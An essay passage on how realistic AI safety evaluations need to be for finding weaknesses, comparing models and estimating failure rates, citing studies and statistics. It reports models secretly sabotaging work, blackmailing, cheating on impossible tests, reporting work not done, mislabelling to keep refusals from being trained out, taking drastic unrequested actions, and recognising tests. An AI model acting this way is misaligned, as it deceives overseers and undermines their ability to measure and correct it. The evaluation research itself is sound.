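The model's behaviour outside a test is especially hard to establish. Lynch and colleagues chose their main cases from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but they acknowledge that it may have recognised one without mentioning it. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its assigned work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. This difference is too small to show whether suspicion had any effect.

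The same doubt applies when a model passes, since it may have behaved well because it recognized the test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate in an older scenario from 0 to about 7 percent. The suppression may have had other effects, but the result suggests that the original 0 percent was partly due to the model recognizing the test.

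### Does realism change the results?

If models behaved the same way in realistic and unrealistic tests, this dispute would matter much less. The evidence so far is mixed.

When Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests about as often as before. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but with wide error bars. With 50 audits per method, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers call the result preliminary. They suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99 percent sure whether it is in a test, and these audits were still clearly distinguishable from real use.

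Anthropic's changes to make Petri more realistic left misconduct rates broadly similar for most of the ten models it tested. But several models showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic attributes this to some models missing opportunities that had become less obvious.

A lower misbehavior rate in realistic audits is hard to interpret because the model may have noticed fewer opportunities to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12 of 100 ordinary audits and 6 of 100 realistic ones. If it noticed the opportunity in every ordinary audit but in only 50 of the realistic ones, it misbehaved in 12 percent of the audits where it noticed the opportunity, whether they were ordinary or realistic. An evaluator can check for this by counting only the runs in which the model opened the relevant file or message.

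Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor revise each action to look more real. With these revisions, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. The audits had changed in the same way for every model: harmful requests were less blatant, events developed more gradually, and the conversations were longer.

GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits was mostly drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to stand down and couldn't reach anyone. The revised audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused in the standard audits when the harm was stated openly, but in the revised audits it often went along with harm that was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 gave in to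 users who pushed back more often in the revised audits, and in long tasks it more often reported work it hadn't done.

An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate one weakness and miss another. The revisions also changed the situations the models faced, so these results don't show that the models behaved differently because they stopped treating the scenarios as possible tests.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar budget to make more attempts. They let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and go back to try other approaches, which gave a median of five to nine branches per audit, depending on the model. For all three models in this comparison, the worst branch was more concerning than the revised audit but far less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18 percent, compared with 28 percent for the revised audit.

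Part of the higher score comes from choosing the worst branch. If each branch has an independent 10 percent chance of misconduct, at least one of eight will contain it 57 percent of the time. Choosing the worst branch helps when the aim is to find misconduct. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more branches for that purpose because current models rarely seem to game their tests, but they favour the realistic audits where gaming is a concern.

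### Finding a weakness

How much realism a test needs depends on its use. Tests meant to find a weakness need the least, because the failure only has to come from something in the agent that would also be present in a realistic situation.

If the tested car crashes in cut-in D, the crash itself means little, because no real car could cross the lane in 0.3 s. But the recording may show that the software lost track of the other car during the sideways movement and took several seconds to find it again. Engineers can repeat the cut-in with a crossing time of 1.5 s, which is possible on a dry road. If the software loses the other car again, the weakness doesn't depend on the impossible motion. If it keeps track of the other car, the engineers have little reason to pursue the original failure.

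With language models, evaluators can keep an artificial scenario and change one detail. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. The correct label was always the same. When Opus 4.8 was told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of calls. When it was told that the wrong label would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 percent.

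The set-up was equally artificial in both versions, so its artificiality alone can't explain the difference. The stated consequence must have affected the answers, though perhaps only in settings like this one. The percentages mean much less. When the labels were defined more strictly, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, saw its error rate fall from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, largely because it then usually gave no valid label.

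### Comparing two systems

A comparison between two systems can still be valid if the test's flaws affect both equally. Anthropic says Petri's scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could elicit the behaviour, a largely arbitrary number.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of seeds. Suppose agent A misbehaves in 10 percent of coding scenarios and 2 percent of chats, while agent B misbehaves in 4 percent of coding scenarios and 6 percent of chats. In a test with equal numbers of coding scenarios and chats, A has the higher overall rate, 6 percent against 5. If real use is 80 percent chat and 20 percent coding, B has the higher rate, 5.6 percent against 3.6.

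Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much the selection of prompts matters. They looked at types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one OpenAI model and the next. A set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as a coin toss. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it in 12 of 13. The difficult prompts were also realistic, since they came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, but they were not a representative sample.

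An imperfect sample can still help. Williams and colleagues also replayed public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these replays, they identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, significantly more often than chance, even though people now use chatbots differently.

Searching for failures in one model also biases comparisons with others. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios while testing particular models, so a low failure rate for a different model may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would make it fail. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not enough to rank models.

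A comparison also goes wrong if only one of the systems recognises the test. Kumarage and colleagues flagged risky behaviour by the model GLM-4.7 in 70.5 percent of scenarios and by its successor, GLM-5, in 14.5 percent. They can't tell whether GLM-5 behaves better or is better at recognising tests.

One version of adaptive stress testing compares a new system with an old one by running both in parallel and searching for the most likely events that make only the new one fail. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The method is good for finding new faults in an update, but it can't show which system is safer overall, because a search for events that make only the old system fail might find just as many.

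### Estimating a rate

Estimating a failure rate requires the most realism. The mix of situations has to match real use, the simulated environment has to respond as a real one would, and the model has to behave as it does outside a test.

Replaying conversations comes close to this for chatbots. Williams and colleagues cut a real conversation off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in each traditional evaluation. According to OpenAI, forecasts based on these replays were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several models.

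Some errors were much larger. One type of misbehaviour was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real surroundings rather than changes in what users wrote. With a perfect copy of the surroundings, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A flaw in the simulation that hardly matters when searching for weaknesses can therefore make a forecast very inaccurate.

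The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then weighting the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling. But a new model may have tools that the old one lacked and fail in situations that none of the old conversations contain, which weighting can't correct for.
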